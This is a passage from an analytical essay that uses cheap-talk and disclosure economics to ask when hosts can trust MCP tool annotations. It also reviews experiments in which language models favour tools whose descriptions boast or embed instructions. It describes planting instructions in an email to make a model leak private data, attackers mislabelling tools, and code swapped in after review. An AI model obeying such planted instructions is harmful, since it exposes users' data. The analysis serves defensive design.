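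The two hints differ most for a vendor paid per call. A prompt that leads users to cancel 5 calls in 100 costs the vendor 5% of its revenue. The customer bears most of the damage from an unsafe call, unless the vendor has to compensate them or loses their business. Duplicate calls bring in a second fee, which weakens the vendor's usual reason to be honest about idempotence. A monthly subscription would remove that incentive, because the vendor would pay to serve duplicate calls and earn nothing from them.

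A hobbyist who publishes a free tool has little reason to lie about it, but also little reason to make sure its annotations are correct. Their accuracy probably depends on how much effort the hobbyist put into them, which may be very little.

### Wanting to tell the truth and knowing it

Sally knows her own ability, and in the models so far the author knows whether the tool is safe. Suppose instead that an employer's engineers always label tools honestly but mistake 20 in every 100 unsafe tools for safe ones. That is above the limit of 18 in the running example, so even with honest labels the host should keep asking about every tool.

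An author may be unable to know the right answer. The correct openWorldHint can depend on where someone else installs the server, and an author whose tool passes requests to another company's service may not know what that service changes or deletes. An attacker, by contrast, usually knows exactly what the tool does but does not want to disclose it.

Some risks come from combining tools. The March post by Model Context Protocol gives the example of a tool that searches emails, which becomes much more dangerous when the same session includes a tool that can send data out. Someone can then plant instructions in an email to get the model to read private data and transmit it. The email tool's author could annotate it honestly and the host still would not know whether it was safe to run, because the user chooses which tools to combine.

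A server therefore deserves trust only if its author is both honest and well informed. A company login is good evidence of honesty but much weaker evidence that the author understands all four definitions.

### Ranking one's own tools

An author who cannot credibly call any one tool safe may still be able to say credibly which of two is safer, even if the host does not know that exactly one is unsafe. Suppose a server has two tools, each with an independent 10% chance of being unsafe, and the author names the safer one, choosing at random if both are safe or both are unsafe. The named tool is unsafe only if both are, and the chance of that is 0.1 × 0.1, or 1%. This is below the 2% threshold, so the host can run the named tool without asking.

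The tool the author doesn't name is unsafe if at least one of the two is. The chance of that is 19%, so the host keeps asking about it. As before, the host skips the prompt for one tool whichever the author names, so an author who values both equally gains nothing by lying. The host's expected loss is 50 × 0.01 = 0.5 on the named tool and 1 on the other, so its average loss per tool falls from 1 to 0.75.

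*Persuasion by Cheap Talk* (Chakraborty and Harbaugh, 2010) proves a general version that also covers an expert who cares more about one item than another. Suppose an author values autonomy for tool A four times as much as for tool B. An ordinary ranking would fail because the author would always put A first, but the host can allow for this by giving less weight to praise for A.

Suppose the autonomy each tool deserves is equally likely to be any number between 0 and 1, as in Crawford and Sobel's model. Without a message, the host grants each tool 0.5. In an equilibrium calculated from Chakraborty and Harbaugh's construction, praise for A raises A's autonomy only to 0.56 and lowers B's to 0.26, while praise for B raises B's to 0.74 and lowers A's to 0.44. The author's payoff, four times A's autonomy plus B's, is 2.5 after either message, so the author has no reason to lie.

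Such a balance always exists under their assumptions. Each combination of the two tools' values corresponds to a point in a square, and a line through the centre divides the square in two. The author says which side of the line the true point is on. Rotating the line by half a turn swaps the meanings of the two messages, so the message the author preferred at the start is the less attractive one at the end. At some angle in between, the author must be indifferent between them.

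The proof requires that the author knows at least two things the host does not, and that the host knows exactly what the author wants. The author's preferences must not depend on the truth, and they must change smoothly with the host's estimates. The host must also consider every combination of values possible, including one safe tool next to a dangerous one. Servers often offer several tools, and an author who always dislikes approval prompts has preferences that don't depend on the truth. Approval prompts don't meet the smoothness condition, because the host either shows one or doesn't, but the two-tool example works without smoothness.

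Knowing what the author wants is harder. A host might guess from a commercial server's prices which tools matter most to the vendor, but it cannot tell which tool an attacker needs. Chakraborty and Harbaugh show that experts can still communicate some information if those with unexpected motives are rare enough, though those few always recommend the same thing. An attacker would therefore always name the malicious tool as the safer one. If attackers are rare, a host might still learn from other servers' rankings, but the rankings would not protect it from the attackers.

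The independence assumption is also weak, because an attacker or a careless author may well publish two unsafe tools together. If 3% of servers had two unsafe tools, the tool named as safer would be unsafe at least 3% of the time, and the host would have to ask about it too. An author can also change the comparison by adding a dangerous tool that nobody will ever call and ranking the real one above it, whereas the expert in the model cannot add items to the list.

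Comparisons can also mislead when the listener can reject every option. *Pandering to Persuade* (Che et al.) shows that an adviser then sometimes recommends an option the listener is more likely to accept instead of the best one. A host can always reject every claim and ask about everything, so an author might likewise rank the most familiar-looking tool first instead of the safest.

MCP has no field for a server to rank its tools. Hosts could force servers to compare their tools by letting only half of each server's tools run without user approval, but this would punish a server whose tools were all harmless and reward one that added decoy tools.

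### One hint with two uses

A host can also learn from a biased author if the statement has a second effect that the author cares about. *Cheap Talk with Two Audiences* (Farrell and Gibbons, 1989) gives the example of a firm that wants investors to think its profits are high and its union to think they are low. Neither would believe the firm in private, but a public statement can be credible because a lie that helps the firm with one audience hurts it with the other.

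In MCP, the two audiences can be parts of the same host or different hosts. Claude Code uses readOnlyHint to decide which tools can run in parallel, according to MCP Blog (2026), while VS Code uses it for approval and Codex CLI uses it for both. A small agent library on docs.rs uses one read-only hint both to run tools in parallel and to allow them in a restricted permission mode.

Suppose a tool writes data and its author is deciding whether to label it read-only. Avoiding the prompt is worth 3 to the author. Let w be the author's benefit from having calls run one at a time instead of in parallel. This benefit is positive if parallel calls would overwrite each other's changes and bring complaints. If they never conflict, it is zero or negative, because parallel calls finish sooner. An honest label gives up the 3 and gains w, so the author is honest only if w is at least 3. If the tool really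 is read-only, an honest label brings fewer prompts and faster calls, so the author has no reason to lie.

| Benefit of running writes one at a time (w) | With separate hints | With one shared hint |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | Honest about parallel use, dishonest about approval | Honest |
| 2 | Honest about parallel use, dishonest about approval | Dishonest |
| −1 | Dishonest about both | Dishonest |

In the first row, the author's reason to be accurate for the scheduler also keeps the hint accurate for the approval system, which Farrell and Gibbons call one-sided discipline. They call the second row subversion. A separate hint for the scheduler would have been accurate, but the author's wish to avoid a prompt makes the shared hint unreliable for both uses. Host developers who reuse readOnlyHint for approval can therefore make it less reliable for parallel execution, where it may have worked well.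 The firm's case, in which neither audience would believe the firm if addressed alone, has no close parallel here, because authors want their tools to appear read-only for both uses.

GitHub's MCP server also uses the read-only hint itself. Its read-only mode offers only tools annotated as read-only, and about 17% of the server's users turn this mode on, according to Model Context Protocol. If GitHub annotated a tool that makes changes as read-only, the tool would appear in a mode that customers chose to avoid changes. This gives GitHub a reason to annotate accurately that doesn't depend on approval prompts in other companies' hosts.

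Battaglini and Makarov, in *Cheap Talk with Multiple Audiences*, tested such games in a laboratory and found clear evidence that adding a second audience changes what senders tell the first. Whether this happens with tool annotations depends on the size of w. For many tools that write data, parallel calls pose little risk to the tool's author. Sending two emails at once, for example, causes no conflict.

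Farrell and Gibbons also assume that both audiences hear the same message. A server that could identify the host might send VS Code one set of annotations and Claude Code another, and the discipline that comes from addressing both at once would disappear. Their model has only two possible states, while a tool may be read-only, add data or destroy it. *A Cheap Talk Game with Multiple Audiences* (McLean, 2008) shows that with three types of sender, private messages can sometimes convey information when no public message is credible. In the two-state model, a sender who would be honest with each audience separately can also make a credible public statement.

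The author must also care about both effects. A vendor loses customers if parallel writes corrupt their files, but an attacker who needs one unseen call to steal a password loses nothing if the host schedules that call badly.

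## If safety can be proved, does silence reveal danger?

A buyer who hears that a box holds 100 apples can open it and count them. Economists who study such claims assume verifiable disclosure, meaning the sender can prove a fact or stay silent but cannot prove anything false. If authors could prove that their tools were safe, a host could learn a lot even if every author wanted to avoid the approval prompt, because an author with an unsafe tool could not do so.

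### How unraveling works

*The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality* (Grossman, 1981) and *Good News and Bad News* (Milgrom, 1981) showed that, under certain conditions, a sender's silence reveals what the sender is withholding.

Suppose a tool deserves one of five levels of autonomy, 0, 0.25, 0.5, 0.75 or 1, all equally likely. The tool's author knows the level, can prove it for free and wants as much autonomy for the tool as possible. The host grants a proven tool the level it deserves, and grants a silent tool the average level deserved by the tools it believes are silent. The table starts from the assumption that no author proves anything.

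| Levels that stay silent | Autonomy for a silent tool | Levels whose authors gain by proving |
|---|---|---|
| 0, 0.25, 0.5, 0.75, 1 | 0.5 | 0.75 and 1 |
| 0, 0.25, 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.5 |
| 0, 0.25 | 0.125 | 0.25 |
| 0 | 0 | none |

The rows are steps in the host's reasoning, so no time has to pass between them. In any silent group with more than one level, the best tools deserve more autonomy than the group's average, so their authors do better by proving it. This unraveling continues until only the worst level is left, so the host concludes that a silent tool deserves no autonomy.

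Vague statements don't help the author either. In Grossman's example, buyers can see that a box holds between 0 and 100 apples, and the seller may say anything true about the number. If the seller says that there are at least six, buyers conclude that there are exactly six, because a seller with seven would have said "at least seven". Buyers only need to understand what the seller wants, so they can draw this conclusion without any experience of the seller. The same is true of a host connecting to a server for the first time.

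In the running example, authors would prove that the 900 safe tools are safe. The host would run those tools without asking and prompt the user before running the other 100, which come without proof, for an average loss of 0.1 per tool. Truthful labels would give the same result, but proof doesn't rely on authors being honest.

The argument needs four assumptions. The first two are that proof is free and that false proof is impossible. The third is that the host knows the author has proof, just as Grossman's buyers know that the seller has counted the apples. The fourth is that the host assumes the worst about anything the author leaves out. Milgrom points out another equilibrium, in which the buyer ignores even precise reports, so the salesman reports nothing useful. He rules it out by requiring the buyer to act on any report that is relevant to the purchase.

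### When proof costs something

Jovanovic (1982), in *Truthful Disclosure of Information*, and Verrecchia (1983) dropped the assumption that proof is free. Smith, in *Disclosure and Financial Markets Lecture 8*, sets out the resulting model for a firm that can disclose its value to investors, and the same equations apply to a tool's author. Suppose the autonomy t that a tool deserves is equally likely to be any number between 0 and 1, and proving it lowers the author's payoff by 0.1, measured in the same units as autonomy.

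An author who proves t ends up with t − 0.1. If all tools below some cutoff T stay silent, they deserve T/2 on average, so the host grants a silent tool T/2. The author of a tool exactly at the cutoff must be indifferent between proof and silence:

T − 0.1 = T/2, and therefore T = 0.2.

When proof costs 0.1, the bottom 20% of tools stay silent, and the host grants each of them 0.1. A tool that deserves 0.15 gets less than it should, but proving its level would leave its author with only 0.05 after the cost. For any cost c, the cutoff for staying silent is 2c, so at a cost of 0.5 nobody proves anything.

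At a cost of 0.1, silence is still a bad sign, but some merely poor tools now stay silent along with the worst ones. The host loses little from this, because it makes mistakes only about silent tools. These are a share T of all tools, and the host's average squared error on them is T²/12, so its overall loss is T³/12, compared with 1/12 if it knew nothing. At this cost the cutoff T is 0.2, and the loss is 0.8% of the loss without information. At a cost of 0.3, 60% of tools stay silent and the figure rises to 22%.

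Four in five authors spend 0.1 to provide this precision, an average of 0.08 per tool. Yet the average autonomy across all tools remains 0.5, because the host is right on average with or without proof. Smith notes that a firm in this position would prefer to commit never to disclose. Jovanovic concludes that markets produce more disclosure than is socially optimal, though he warns that this may depend on special features of his model, especially the assumption that nobody can misrepresent the facts. His conclusion may not apply to tools that can hurt outsiders, such as a customer whose records a company's agent deletes.

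One cost of proving safety by publishing source code is that competitors can copy it. Smith notes that these models are often criticized for assuming the cost of disclosure is the same whatever the firm has to disclose. For tools, the cost probably depends on complexity. A reviewer can read a currency converter's code in minutes, but might need weeks for a connector to a company's database. An author may therefore stay silent because the tool is complicated rather than dangerous.

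These failures of unraveling often don't change what a host should do if its only choice is whether to ask. Suppose 300 of the 900 safe tools come without proof because their authors find it too much trouble. The silent group then contains those 300 tools and the 100 unsafe ones. The host should still ask about all 400, because 25% of them are unsafe, far above its 2% threshold. As long as no unsafe tool can be proved safe, a silent tool is at least as likely to be unsafe as the average tool. A host that would ask if it knew nothing should therefore also ask when an author is silent.

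Where unsafe tools are rare, the right response to silence depends on how many other authors have proof. Suppose 10 tools in 1,000 are unsafe. If no author has proof, the host runs every tool without asking, since 1% is below the 2% threshold. Once more than 500 of the 990 safe tools have proof, fewer than 500 tools are silent, and the 10 unsafe ones make up more than 2% of them. The host should then ask about every silent tool. A silent author's tool now triggers prompts even though the author has changed nothing, which gives the author a reason to get proof too.

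### When some authors have no proof

Cost can't be the only reason for silence. Dye (1985), in *Disclosure of Nonproprietary Information*, asks why managers withhold information whose release would not affect their firm's future earnings. One reason is that investors can't tell a manager with bad news from one with no news. Jung and Kwon (1988) also study this reason in *Disclosure when the Market is Unsure of Information Endowment of Managers*. In Smith's account, the silent manager may also know the truth but have no credible way to convey it. Many developers of safe tools likewise have no credible way to convey that their tools are safe.

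Let u be the share of authors who have no proof, whatever their tools deserve. Their tools deserve 0.5 on average. The other authors can prove t for free, but they stay silent if t is below a cutoff T. The silent group then consists of a share u of all tools, with an average of 1/2, and a share (1 − u)T, with an average of T/2. The host grants a silent tool the average of the whole group:

(u/2 + (1 − u)T²/2) / (u + (1 − u)T).

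Because proof is free for those who have it, an author exactly at the cutoff is indifferent when this average equals T. Setting the two equal and multiplying out gives

T² = u(1 − T)², and therefore T = √u / (1 + √u).

If half of all authors have proof, u is 0.5 and the cutoff is 0.707/1.707, or about 0.41. If 90% have it, u is 0.1 and the cutoff is 0.316/1.316, or about 0.24. The table adds two more cases and shows the share of tools that stay silent, which is √u.

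| Authors who have proof | Cutoff below which they hide it | Tools that stay silent | Host's loss, relative to no information |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | 0.09 | 10% | 3% |
| 90% | 0.24 | 32% | 23% |
| 50% | 0.41 | 71% | 69% |
| 10% | 0.49 | 95% | 95% |

When a few authors are silent because they have no proof, many others can use silence to hide something. In the top row, only one author in a hundred lacks proof, but ten in a hundred are silent, so nine of those ten are hiding something. Tools from authors without proof deserve 0.5 on average, but because they can't be told apart from the tools of authors who are hiding something, they get 0.41 when half of all authors have proof and only 0.09 when nearly all do. A rule that made proof common would therefore be hardest on hobbyists and others who still couldn't get it.

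Bad news from another source can lead an author to publish proof they had been hiding. Jung and Kwon suggest that if investors learn something bad on their own, managers may release information showing that things are not as bad as feared. Suppose half of all authors have proof, and one hides proof that a tool deserves an estimate of 0.3 because silence leaves the host's estimate at 0.41. If a critical security report lowers the host's estimate to 0.2, the author gains by publishing the proof. The host can then also infer that the author had it all along.

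### Sceptical defaults that accept a bare claim

MCP's defaults resemble the scepticism in Milgrom's model. Model Context Protocol (2026) describes the specification as one that "assumes the worst until told otherwise". The rule applies to each annotation separately, so if an author marks a tool as non-destructive but omits openWorldHint, the host should still assume that the tool interacts with the outside world.

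An author can claim that a tool is safe just by adding an annotation, and a false annotation is as easy to write as a true one. In Grossman's model, sellers can back a statement with a guarantee, and buyers treat a seller who makes one without a guarantee as if he had said nothing. The specification's rule about untrusted servers has the same effect, since a host that ignores their annotations treats a claim of safety like silence. The problem arises when a host applies the sceptical defaults to silent authors but believes everyone who makes a claim.

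In such a host, proving that a tool is safe would gain an honest author no more than claiming it without proof, so nobody has a reason to provide proof. If authors respond to these incentives, they all claim safety, and the host loses as much as if it ran every tool without asking. The defaults then apply only to authors who left the annotations blank, who may well be more honest than those who filled them in.

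A host can also learn little from missing annotations at present. MCP made them optional to keep the barrier low for server authors, and many servers have none, according to Model Context Protocol. Some server authors may have something to hide, but others never got round to adding them or were unsure of the definitions. Annotations aren't proof, so omitting one can't be a sign that proof is missing.

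Many hosts do not follow the sceptical defaults. Suppose every author can prove a tool's safety for free, but a host grants silent tools 0.5, as if they were average. Authors whose tools deserve less than 0.5 then stay silent, and those tools get 0.5 although they deserve 0.25 on average. The host's loss is half what it would be with no information, whereas a sceptical host would lose nothing. The 32 hosts in Yao and colleagues' study that run every tool without approval give silent tools the best possible treatment, so authors gain nothing from these hosts by proving that a tool is safe. Experiments can test whether people and language models are sceptical enough of silence.

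### What could count as proof

Model Context Protocol (2025), an earlier edition of the specification, warns that tools represent arbitrary code execution and says users should understand what each tool does before they authorise it. A tool's code is the most direct evidence of what it does, provided that the inspected code is the code that runs.

When a server runs on the user's own machine, the host can check that it is the version reviewers read. Reviewers can publish a cryptographic hash of that version, a short fingerprint that in practice changes whenever the file does. Before starting the server, the host can compute the hash of its own copy and compare the two. If the author distributes a compiled program, reviewers also need a reproducible build, one where anyone who compiles the published source code gets an identical file. Otherwise, they might read one program while users run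 another. The check must also cover the libraries the server loads, because a harmless-looking program can call a harmful library.

Once users can check a file's hash against the reviewed version, one careful review can serve every host that runs that version. Sharing the review matters because no single user would pay an expert for weeks of reading to avoid a few prompts. But a matching hash proves only that the reviewers and the user have the same file, not that the reviewers understood it or were independent of the author.

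A reproducible test record would often take less work to produce. It would list the inputs to each call, the state of the system before and after, and the output, so that anyone with a copy of the tool could repeat the calls and compare. This makes it risky to invent results, but the author could still run many tests and publish only the good ones.

Milgrom analyses a similar problem, in which a salesman has many pieces of data but the buyer can take in only a few. In equilibrium, the salesman reports the most favourable ones, and the buyer assumes that the rest are no better than the worst of these. Suppose that an author scores a tool from 0 to 1 in 100 tests and publishes the best ten scores, the lowest of which is 0.9. The host should assume that the other 90 scores were 0.9 or lower. If the tests are pass-or-fail and the author publishes ten passes, the tool could have failed all the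 other 90.

The host may not know how many tests the author ran. Milgrom acknowledges that his full-disclosure result assumes a buyer can verify the statement "I have reported everything I know", and few authors could prove that about their own testing. Someone else could choose the tests, or the author could publish the full list before running any of them. Hosts would then know which results were missing and could assume the worst about them.

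### Proving that a tool never does something

Even a complete test record is much better at proving that a tool can do something than at proving that it never does. If a tool deletes a file once, that call proves that it can delete files. But 1,000 calls without a deletion don't prove that it never deletes files, because that claim covers every possible call.

All four of MCP's reassuring values are claims of this second kind. To be read-only, for example, a tool must leave its environment unchanged on every call. Each of the four worrying values can be proved with one example. An author can therefore easily prove that a tool is destructive, which few want to do, but cannot prove by testing that it is safe.

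This is the opposite of what unraveling requires, which is that an author with a good tool can show that it is good. The argument works better for competence than for safety. An author can prove with one call that a tool can extract the text from a scanned page, so a host has some reason to doubt a text-extraction tool whose author never does this.

More calls can't prove that a tool is safe, because there are usually too many inputs to try. A tool that accepts any string of 20 lower-case letters has about 2 × 10²⁸ possible inputs, and any one could trigger a deletion. A tool's behaviour can also depend on things other than the input, such as the date, the number of earlier calls or who is calling. An author who expects an inspection can write a tool that behaves well until the inspection is over.

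The tester may also miss what happens in a call. A server that returns the correct weather forecast may have sent a copy of the request to someone else, and the reply wouldn't show it. Testers can record every file the program changes and every connection it opens if it runs on their own machine, but not if it runs on the author's.

Clean calls are still useful evidence. One bad call disproves a reassuring annotation, and many clean ones can show statistically that accidental faults are rare, if the tests resemble real use. But no number of clean calls amounts to the kind of proof that Grossman and Milgrom assume.

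Code can sometimes provide that proof. No general procedure can decide for every program whether it will ever write a file, which follows from a theorem Henry Gordon Rice published in 1953. But people can still prove that particular programs never will. If a program contains no instruction that could write to a file and cannot load or start other code that does, it will not write to one. Authors who want to prove their tools safe therefore have a reason to keep them small.

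A host can also make the claim true by removing the tool's ability to do harm. A program in a sandbox with no network connection can't send data over the internet, and one with read-only access to a folder can't delete the files in it. A user can give a remote server a database login that permits only reading. The host then doesn't have to trust the annotation or inspect the code, but it does have to trust the sandbox or the database. This fails when the tool needs the dangerous ability to do its job. An email tool must be able to send messages, and that permission usually lets it send the wrong ones too.

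If a tool can be neither inspected nor restricted, hardly any author can prove that it never leaks data. This resembles the bottom row of the table above, where 10% of authors have proof and the host's loss is 95% of what it would be with no information. The host then learns almost nothing from silence about leaks, and if it asks the user, it does so because of its prior belief.

Grossman suggests that sellers who cannot prove quality at a reasonable cost offer warranties against something the buyer can observe. A car maker may be unable to prove that a car is well built, but it can promise to pay if the car breaks down. A tool vendor could promise to pay if a call destroys a customer's files. This would work less well for leaks, since customers may never discover a leak or be able to show which tool caused it. Grossman also assumes that the buyer can't affect the chance of a breakdown, but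 with an agent, the host's model chooses the inputs, so a vendor could blame the model for a deletion.

### Code that changes after the proof

An author can replace a tool's code after a review. If the server runs on the user's own machine, the host can detect the change by comparing hashes each time it starts the server. Many users lose this protection because they start servers with a command that fetches the latest version of a package, which may not have been reviewed.

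A remote server is harder to check because its code runs on the author's machines, and nothing in its replies identifies the program that produced them. Even if the author publishes the source code and a reviewer confirms that it is harmless, the server can run something else. An honest author can also make the review out of date with a routine update, or by changing which company's service the tool relies on.

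MCP's July 2026 revision helps with a smaller problem, because lists of tools no longer vary between connections, according to Model Context Protocol. A reviewer who requests a compliant server's list should therefore see the same annotations as an ordinary user connected at the same time, and a host can compare today's list with an earlier one. But the server's author can still change the code without changing the list.

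Suppose a proof establishes that a remote tool is safe today, and in each later month there is a 1% chance that an update makes it unsafe. After two months, the chance that the tool is unsafe is 1.99%, just below the host's threshold of 2%. After three months it is 2.97%, and the host should go back to asking unless it has new proof. This calculation assumes that changes are accidental. An attacker could pass the review and replace the code the same afternoon, so the proof is of little use even on the first day if the server's author might be an attacker.

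Remote attestation can connect a proof to the code that is running now. A security chip in the server's machine records the hash of the loaded program and signs it with a key that the author can't extract. If the host checks the signature and the hash matches the version that reviewers read, the author can't secretly substitute another program. The host has to trust the chip's maker and repeat the check whenever the server restarts. Attestation also covers only the machine with the chip. If the reviewed program forwards a request to another company's service, the host has no proof of what that service does with it.

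## Do people and models doubt claims enough?

Proving that a tool is safe benefits its author only if hosts think less of tools that come without proof. And if every author would use a label, hosts will ignore it only if they realise this. Both arguments assume a sceptical reader. Economists have tested this assumption on people in the laboratory, and since 2025 researchers have measured how language models respond to the wording of tool descriptions.

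### Trusting more than theory allows

In laboratory versions of Crawford and Sobel's game, a sender sends a message about a hidden number to a receiver, who tries to match the number. The sender earns most if the receiver's choice is somewhat too high. Cai and Wang (2006), in *Overcommunication in strategic information transmission games*, ran such a game with five possible numbers. Senders revealed more, and receivers relied more on the messages, than the most informative equilibrium predicts. Average earnings were still very close to the prediction.

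*Numeric vs natural language messages in experimental cheap talk games* reviews 25 years of later experiments and reports similar results. As the theory predicts, subjects convey less information as their interests diverge. But senders add some amount to the true number rather than giving a vague interval, and the language models in Hasani Balyani and colleagues' experiment did much the same. A receiver who knew the usual amount could subtract it and learn more than in equilibrium.

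One explanation is that people think only a few steps ahead. Exact claims would mean nothing if everyone followed the cycle of exaggeration and correction to its end, but some of the original honesty survives if people stop early. Hsieh and Wang (2016), in *Cheap Talk Games*, sorted Taiwanese subjects into types by how many steps they took. These subjects also revealed more than equilibrium predicts in a game with five possible numbers, but came closer to equilibrium in a simpler game with three. An MCP annotation has only two values, so its author may find the self-serving choice easier to spot.

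The receivers' trust wasn't necessarily a mistake, because the messages carried more information than the theory predicts. Taking claims literally can also be a good policy when interests are close. Suppose every server exaggerates by b and the host believes it. Leaving aside tools near the top of the scale, the host is always wrong by b, so its loss is b². With b = 0.05, that is 3% of the loss it would have with no information, compared with 19% in the most informative equilibrium. The server has no reason to exaggerate further, since it already gets the autonomy it wants. Believing the claim literally is worse than ignoring it only when b is above about 0.3.

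Approval prompts are different because an author who always wants to avoid the prompt has no reason to stop exaggerating at any point. In the running example, a host would do worse by believing such authors than by always showing the prompt.

### Readers who forgive silence

Experiments on disclosure show a clearer mistake. In *Is No News (Perceived As) Bad News?*, Jin, Luca and Martin (2021) had senders choose whether to disclose private information to a receiver. Senders disclosed favourable information and withheld unfavourable information, and many receivers weren't sceptical enough about what they had not been told. If receivers had assumed the worst about silence, senders would have disclosed everything but the worst news.

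The experiment also recorded what each side believed. Senders' beliefs about how receivers would act were accurate on average, and the more lenient they expected receivers to be, the more they withheld. Receivers acted in line with their own beliefs, so their error was misjudging what silence meant, not simply carelessness. Jin and colleagues found this error when receivers played without repeated feedback.

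Feedback could help the host in the earlier example, which grants silent tools 0.5 when proof is free, although those tools deserve only 0.25 on average. If the host finds this out, it lowers its grant to 0.25. Authors whose tools deserve between 0.25 and 0.5 then provide proof, and the average for silent tools falls to 0.125. As a share of its loss with no information, the host's loss falls from 50% to 6% after one correction and 0.8% after two.

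Without feedback, the host stays at 50%. A host rarely learns how safe a silent tool was, since a normal result doesn't rule out a leak. So unless someone inspects tools and reports back, hosts are more like the subjects who got no repeated feedback.

Shoppers may have made a similar mistake with salad dressing. Mathios (2000), in *The Impact of Mandatory Disclosure Laws on Product Choices*, used supermarket scanner data from before and after the US Nutrition Labeling and Education Act required nutrition labels on most foods. While labels were voluntary, all low-fat dressings had one and most higher-fat dressings did not. This looks like unraveling that stopped early, since fat content still varied widely among the unlabeled dressings. Once labels became compulsory, the fattest dressings lost a significant share of their sales.

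Falling sales alone don't show that shoppers were gullible. A shopper who correctly guessed the average fat content of unlabelled dressings would still have underestimated it for the fattiest ones. But if shoppers had been fully sceptical, makers of the less fatty unlabelled dressings would have had a reason to label them. High disclosure costs could explain why they didn't, but Mathios describes the ways to disclose as credible and cheap. Perhaps many buyers of high-fat dressings did not care about fat until they saw the fat content on the label.

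Not every reader has to be credulous for silence to pay. Suppose a share c of hosts grant silent tools 0.5, while the other hosts correctly work out what silent tools deserve on average. Authors can prove t for free and care about their tool's average autonomy across all hosts. If tools below a cutoff T stay silent, the sceptical hosts grant them T/2. An author at the cutoff is indifferent between proof and silence when

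T = 0.5c + (1 − c)T/2, and therefore T = c / (1 + c).

The table shows each kind of host's loss relative to its loss with no information.

| Credulous hosts | Tools that stay silent | Loss for a sceptical host | Loss for a credulous host |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 9% | 0.1% | 23% |
| 20% | 17% | 0.5% | 35% |
| 50% | 33% | 4% | 48% |
| 90% | 47% | 11% | 50% |

Credulous hosts bear most of the loss, but sceptical hosts partly protect them. When only one host in ten is credulous, most authors provide proof to satisfy the other nine, and the credulous host sees it too. The sceptics also lose something, because some authors who could have proved their tools' worth stay silent, leaving the sceptics to guess.

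### Boasts that win a model's choice

A language model that picks a tool by its description is also a receiver, but its mistakes affect which tool gets called rather than whether the user sees a prompt. Faghih, Wang and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Gaming Tool Preferences in Agentic LLMs* with the Berkeley Function-Calling Leaderboard, a benchmark of user requests that a model must answer by calling a tool with the right inputs. They took 258 requests, each with one suitable tool, and added a copy of the tool with the same interface but an edited description. They showed every model each pair in both orders.

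For two of the models, the table shows the ratio of correct uses of the edited copy to correct uses of the original. A ratio of 1 means the edit had no effect.

| Text added to the description | GPT-4.1 | Qwen2.5-7B |
|---|---|---|
| Claim to be the most effective function, plus advice to call it whenever possible | 7.5 | 7.8 |
| Only the claim to be the most effective | 4.4 | 3.2 |
| Only the advice to call it whenever possible | 3.0 | 2.0 |
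| Claim to be actively maintained | 4.3 | 1.8 |
| "Developed by Google" | 1.4 | 1.0 |
| Claim that over 100,000 users trust it | 1.3 | 1.0 |

Combining several edits raised the ratio above 11 for both models. Across ten models, the tool edited to include an assertive sentence like the one in the top row beat the original by 81.8% to 7.3%.

The third row doesn't fit the economic models well. In those models, a message changes what the receiver does only by changing what the receiver believes, but advice to call a tool whenever possible gives no reason to think the tool is better. Since a language model takes its instructions as text, it may treat part of a description as an instruction. A host that wants a sceptical model therefore has to stop it from following instructions in descriptions as well as from believing their claims.

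In this experiment, choosing the tool with the boastful description did no harm, because both tools worked equally well. GPT-4.1 answered 81.0% of requests correctly when the two descriptions were identical and 78.9% when one had the strongest assertive sentence. Its choice was largely arbitrary, since with identical descriptions it correctly used the tool listed first in 80.2% of cases and the other in 13.6%.

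*Advertising to Agents* (Wang, 2026) tested what happens when the praised tool is worse. In the main experiments, two small OpenAI models, GPT-5.4-nano and GPT-5.4-mini, had to choose one of two tools for each request. The added praise contained no checkable information. For example, it called a tool "world-class" or said that well-known software architects vouched for it. Four such phrases together raised a tool's share of the choices by about 43 percentage points for both models. These results are provisional because independent raters had not finished checking that the phrases contained no factual claims.

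A specification, such as the resolution of a weather forecast in kilometres, had about the same effect as a single superlative, so an author with a real advantage gains little by stating it instead of boasting. But the model isn't obviously wrong to treat the two alike, because it couldn't check the number either. When a reader can't check, an author can make either claim whether or not it's true, although a false number is easier to expose later.

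Praise led to mistakes when a tool's limit was a number. Nano chose a tool whose limit was too small for the task in 16% of trials without praise and in 51% with all four phrases. For mini, the share rose from 0% to 21%. In one case, the task involved a 300 MB file and the praised tool could handle only 5 MB. Neither model chose a tool that didn't cover the required region or language, with or without praise. Wang made this comparison after seeing the data, so it is weaker evidence than the planned tests.

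The comparison most relevant to safety is more reassuring. Praise raised the share of choices going to a tool that asked for unnecessary data access by at most 3 percentage points. However, the user requests in that comparison stated that the task needed no personal data, which real users seldom do.

Inflated descriptions can mislead larger and newer models too. In *Toolflation*, Tang, Bai and colleagues (2026) found that Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol chose well from vendors' own descriptions, but did little better than chance on one platform once rival seller agents had inflated the descriptions.

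### Telling the model to be careful

An obvious remedy is to warn the model. In earlier, exploratory experiments, Wang had five models choose between a neutral and a sales-heavy description of the same tool. One version used the system prompt, the standing instructions a host gives its model, to warn that some tools were commercial partners. Another labeled the sales-heavy tool "Sponsored". The table shows how far the sales-heavy tool's share of choices exceeded 50% with no disclosure, and how many percentage points the label or the warning changed that share in three consumer applications.

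| Model | Lead of the sales-heavy tool | Change with label | Change with warning |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3 | 45 | −3 | +1 |
| o4-mini | 42 | −34 | 0 |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 32 | −26 | 0 |
| GPT-5.4-nano | 31 | −27 | +3 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 18 | −29 | −12 |

The warning made a clear difference only to Claude, which was already the least responsive to sales language. The label worked better, perhaps because it identified the tool, while the warning left the model to work out which descriptions to discount. A warning that told the model to disregard praise might do more. Someone other than the tool's author has to apply the label, since an author who gains from sales language won't volunteer it.

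Changing the format probably helped nano more than a warning would have. When descriptions stated their numeric limits in separate fields with no sales text, nano chose the capable tool in 88% of trials, compared with 49% when the limits were in prose next to praise for the weaker tool. With prose but no praise, it chose the capable tool in 84% of trials, so it could compare the numbers but did so less reliably when praise was present. Separate fields make claims easier to compare but don't make them more accurate, and Wang did not test whether a registry could verify them.

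### How credulity changes the mix of calls

When models respond to praise, tool authors have a reason to supply it. Wang estimates that the four phrases multiplied a tool's odds of being chosen by about 10 for mini and 23 for nano. Suppose two equally good tools each get half of mini's calls. If one author adds the phrases, that tool gets 10 of every 11 calls, or 91%. If the other author does the same, each tool gets half the calls again, and neither author has gained from the effort. Neither can then remove the phrases without their tool's share falling to 9%.

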